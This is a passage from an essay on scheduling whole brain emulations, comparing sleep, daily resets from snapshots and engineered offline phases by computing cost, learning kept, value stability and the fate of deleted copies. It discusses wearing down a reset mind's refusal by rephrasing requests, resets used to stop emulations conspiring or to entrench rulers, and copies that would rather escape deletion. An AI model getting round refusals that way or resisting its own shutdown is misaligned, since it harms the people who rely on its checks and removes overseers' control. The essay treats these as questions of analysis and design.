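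The snapshot would also hold memories that the emulation had not yet slept on. This may not matter much for a copy that runs only until evening, but an emulation that was always restarted from the same afternoon would miss whatever sleep does to connect new knowledge with old.

It would be better to brief one emulation and let it sleep before taking the snapshot. Six hours of briefing and eight of sleep add 14 hours of computing. If ten copies then work for 12 hours each, the operators still get 0.90 hours of work per hour computed, and every copy starts rested and informed. With only one copy, the figure is 0.46, slightly worse than ordinary sleep.

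Operators would also have to reset the virtual sun to the time of the snapshot, or every copy would start with jet lag.

### The same mistake in every copy

If the emulation misread a table the day before the snapshot, every copy will begin with the same false belief. Agreement among a thousand copies may then be no better evidence than one copy's opinion, because they share the same memories and blind spots. Every copy would also inherit any sleep loss the emulation had at the time of the snapshot.

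An emulation that keeps running has some chance of noticing a mistake in a table it uses. If it sees one odd result on Monday and another on Thursday, it may begin to doubt the table. Copies that last only one day might each see a single odd result and dismiss it. Their operators could spot the pattern by comparing the copies' reports, but only if the copies mentioned the odd results.

Resets also make it easier to overcome a refusal. A person who has refused the same request five times becomes suspicious, but a reset emulation doesn't remember the earlier attempts. If each new way of phrasing a request had a 5% chance of success, an operator who tried 20 of them would have about a 64% chance of getting a yes. Anyone who wanted an emulated researcher to act as a check on its employers would have to keep a record of such attempts and show it to every copy.

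### Would resets keep an emulation's values stable?

Shulman sees resets as a safeguard against changes in an emulation's values. Operators would test a snapshot thoroughly, by observing copies in staged situations and examining their software directly. They would then end each working copy before its experiences could change it much. Bostrom mentions frequent resets as a way to stop emulations in sensitive jobs from conspiring.

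The argument for resetting is strong over a single day. A copy that began well rested and never ran for more than 12 hours would avoid nearly all the effects of sleep loss on mood, judgment and honesty. If it became manic or deluded for some other reason, resetting it would end the problem, unless it had already done something irreversible.

The case for resetting is weaker for changes over months or years, because some of them are improvements. Hanson expects older emulations to lie less, commit less crime, trust more and be more conscientious. Operators could start with a snapshot of an older person, but that person would not grow wiser after the snapshot.

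For example, an emulated researcher might spend a day running an experiment on other emulations, see how much they suffer, and resolve never to do it again. After a reset, it would propose the same experiment the next morning. It could read a note saying that a previous copy had objected, but it would not remember seeing the suffering. The operators would also control which notes it received.

Cold Takes discusses this danger for a whole society. A virtual world could reset to an earlier state whenever something its ruler wanted to keep, such as who was in power, was about to change. The same technique might protect basic rights, but according to Cold Takes, the better futures also depend on patience and on wisdom that people do not have yet. Shulman similarly expects that copies of one trusted snapshot could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state.

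Resets would not fully prevent change either, since operators would eventually have to replace their snapshots. If they kept choosing the most productive or most obedient copy, the values of their workforce could shift a little with every choice, even if no single copy lived long enough to change its mind. The operators might not notice that they were also selecting for values.

Old snapshots seem better used as advisers than as reset points. The emulation would go on living and learning, and if its values seemed to have changed, the operators could start a copy from an earlier snapshot and let the two discuss the change. The copy would be the younger mind and may be the one that is wrong, so its view should not automatically win.

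### What happens to the used copies?

The plan depends on copies accepting their own deletion. Shulman admits that an emulation who cared mainly about itself would rather escape, but he expects competition to favour groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared goals. Hanson thinks most emulations would see the end of a spur as a part of their life they choose not to remember, rather than as death.

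Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016) questions this because emulations of ordinary people may not want a short life. In the comments, someone who appears to be Hanson replies that the book relies more on cultural adaptation than on rationality. Culture changes what people accept, but the first emulations would be of people from our own culture.

Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Even those who believe the person survives might object to a reset, because the person keeps every memory while a reset emulation loses a day of them. Shulman compares this loss to waking up after a night of drinking with no memory of it. Most people would mind that less than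 death, though perhaps they wouldn't if it happened every night.

A copy that minded being deleted would be a security risk, and it would be most tired just before its deletion, when it had least to lose. The evidence that tired people cheat more is modest, but operators would be unwise to schedule deletion for when a copy is most tired.

Cold Takes suggests that copies could instead retire to a pleasant virtual life at a very slow speed. Slate Star Codex gives an example where a year at normal speed costs $100. At a thousandth of that speed, a year costs ten cents, so the interest on $10 invested at 1% would pay for it indefinitely. The retired copy would experience about one week every 20 years.

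Retirement takes more resources as the copies accumulate. At a speed factor of 1,000, a 12-hour copy lasts 43.2 seconds of clock time, so a single job would produce 2,000 retired copies a day and 730,000 a year. Running a year's worth of retired copies at a thousandth of human speed would take almost three quarters as much computing as the one copy still at work, plus storage for 730,000 brains. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that slowing an emulation down reduces its computing but not its memory, so beyond some point slowing it further saves very little.

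### Choosing a schedule

Operators could run an emulation's sleep faster than its waking life instead of skipping it. Hanson expects leisure to run faster than work, and Slate Star Codex describes an emulation that takes a week's holiday at a thousand times its working speed. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing. Grace points out that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power, so a night at double speed takes half as long but uses about twice the hardware.

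For example, suppose an emulation works at a speed factor of 1,000 and sleeps at 10,000. Its night takes 2.9 seconds instead of 28.8, and its whole day takes 60.5 seconds instead of 86.4. A company could run 21 such emulations on 20 ordinary machines and one machine ten times as fast, with one emulation asleep at any moment. They would do as much work as 30 emulations that both worked and slept at 1,000, but the hardware would cost about as much as 30 ordinary machines. Faster sleep would still help an operator with a deadline, unless the emulation was already running as fast as the hardware allowed.

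Engineers might also replace sleep with an offline phase of their own design, as some researchers have done in artificial networks. This phase would need to store memories and rebalance synapses without simulating a whole night. The table uses an illustrative figure for it, equal to the computing needed for two ordinary subjective hours. In the rows without resets, the emulation works for 12 hours and has four hours of leisure.

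| Schedule | Work per hour computed | Clock time per cycle | The day's learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hours' sleep at working speed | 0.50 | 86.4 seconds | Survives |
| Eight hours' sleep, ten times faster | 0.50 | 60.5 seconds | Survives |
| Reset after 12 hours, no briefing | 1.00 | 43.2 seconds | Disappears |
| Reset after 12 hours, including three of briefing | 0.75 | 43.2 seconds | Only the notes survive |
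| Six hours' briefing and eight hours' sleep, then ten copies for 12 hours each | 0.90 | 93.6 seconds | The briefing survives, but the copies' own learning disappears |
| Engineered offline phase | 0.67 | 64.8 seconds | Survives if the phase works |

Even an offline phase that took no computing at all would only raise the figure to 0.75, because the emulation would still need leisure. That would be a 50% gain over ordinary sleep, but it would depend on engineers knowing everything important that sleep does. They might omit a function whose absence took months to show. Operators could compare a copy that used the new phase with one that slept, but the comparison would have to run long enough to detect slow damage, and the first copy would bear the risk.

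Ordinary sleep is the safest choice for an emulated researcher because it requires the fewest assumptions about how the brain works and preserves what the researcher learns. Operators could still copy the researcher each morning for small jobs that need no follow-up, such as checking a calculation or looking for gaps in an argument. Each copy could leave a short note, and the original would read the few that mattered before going to sleep.
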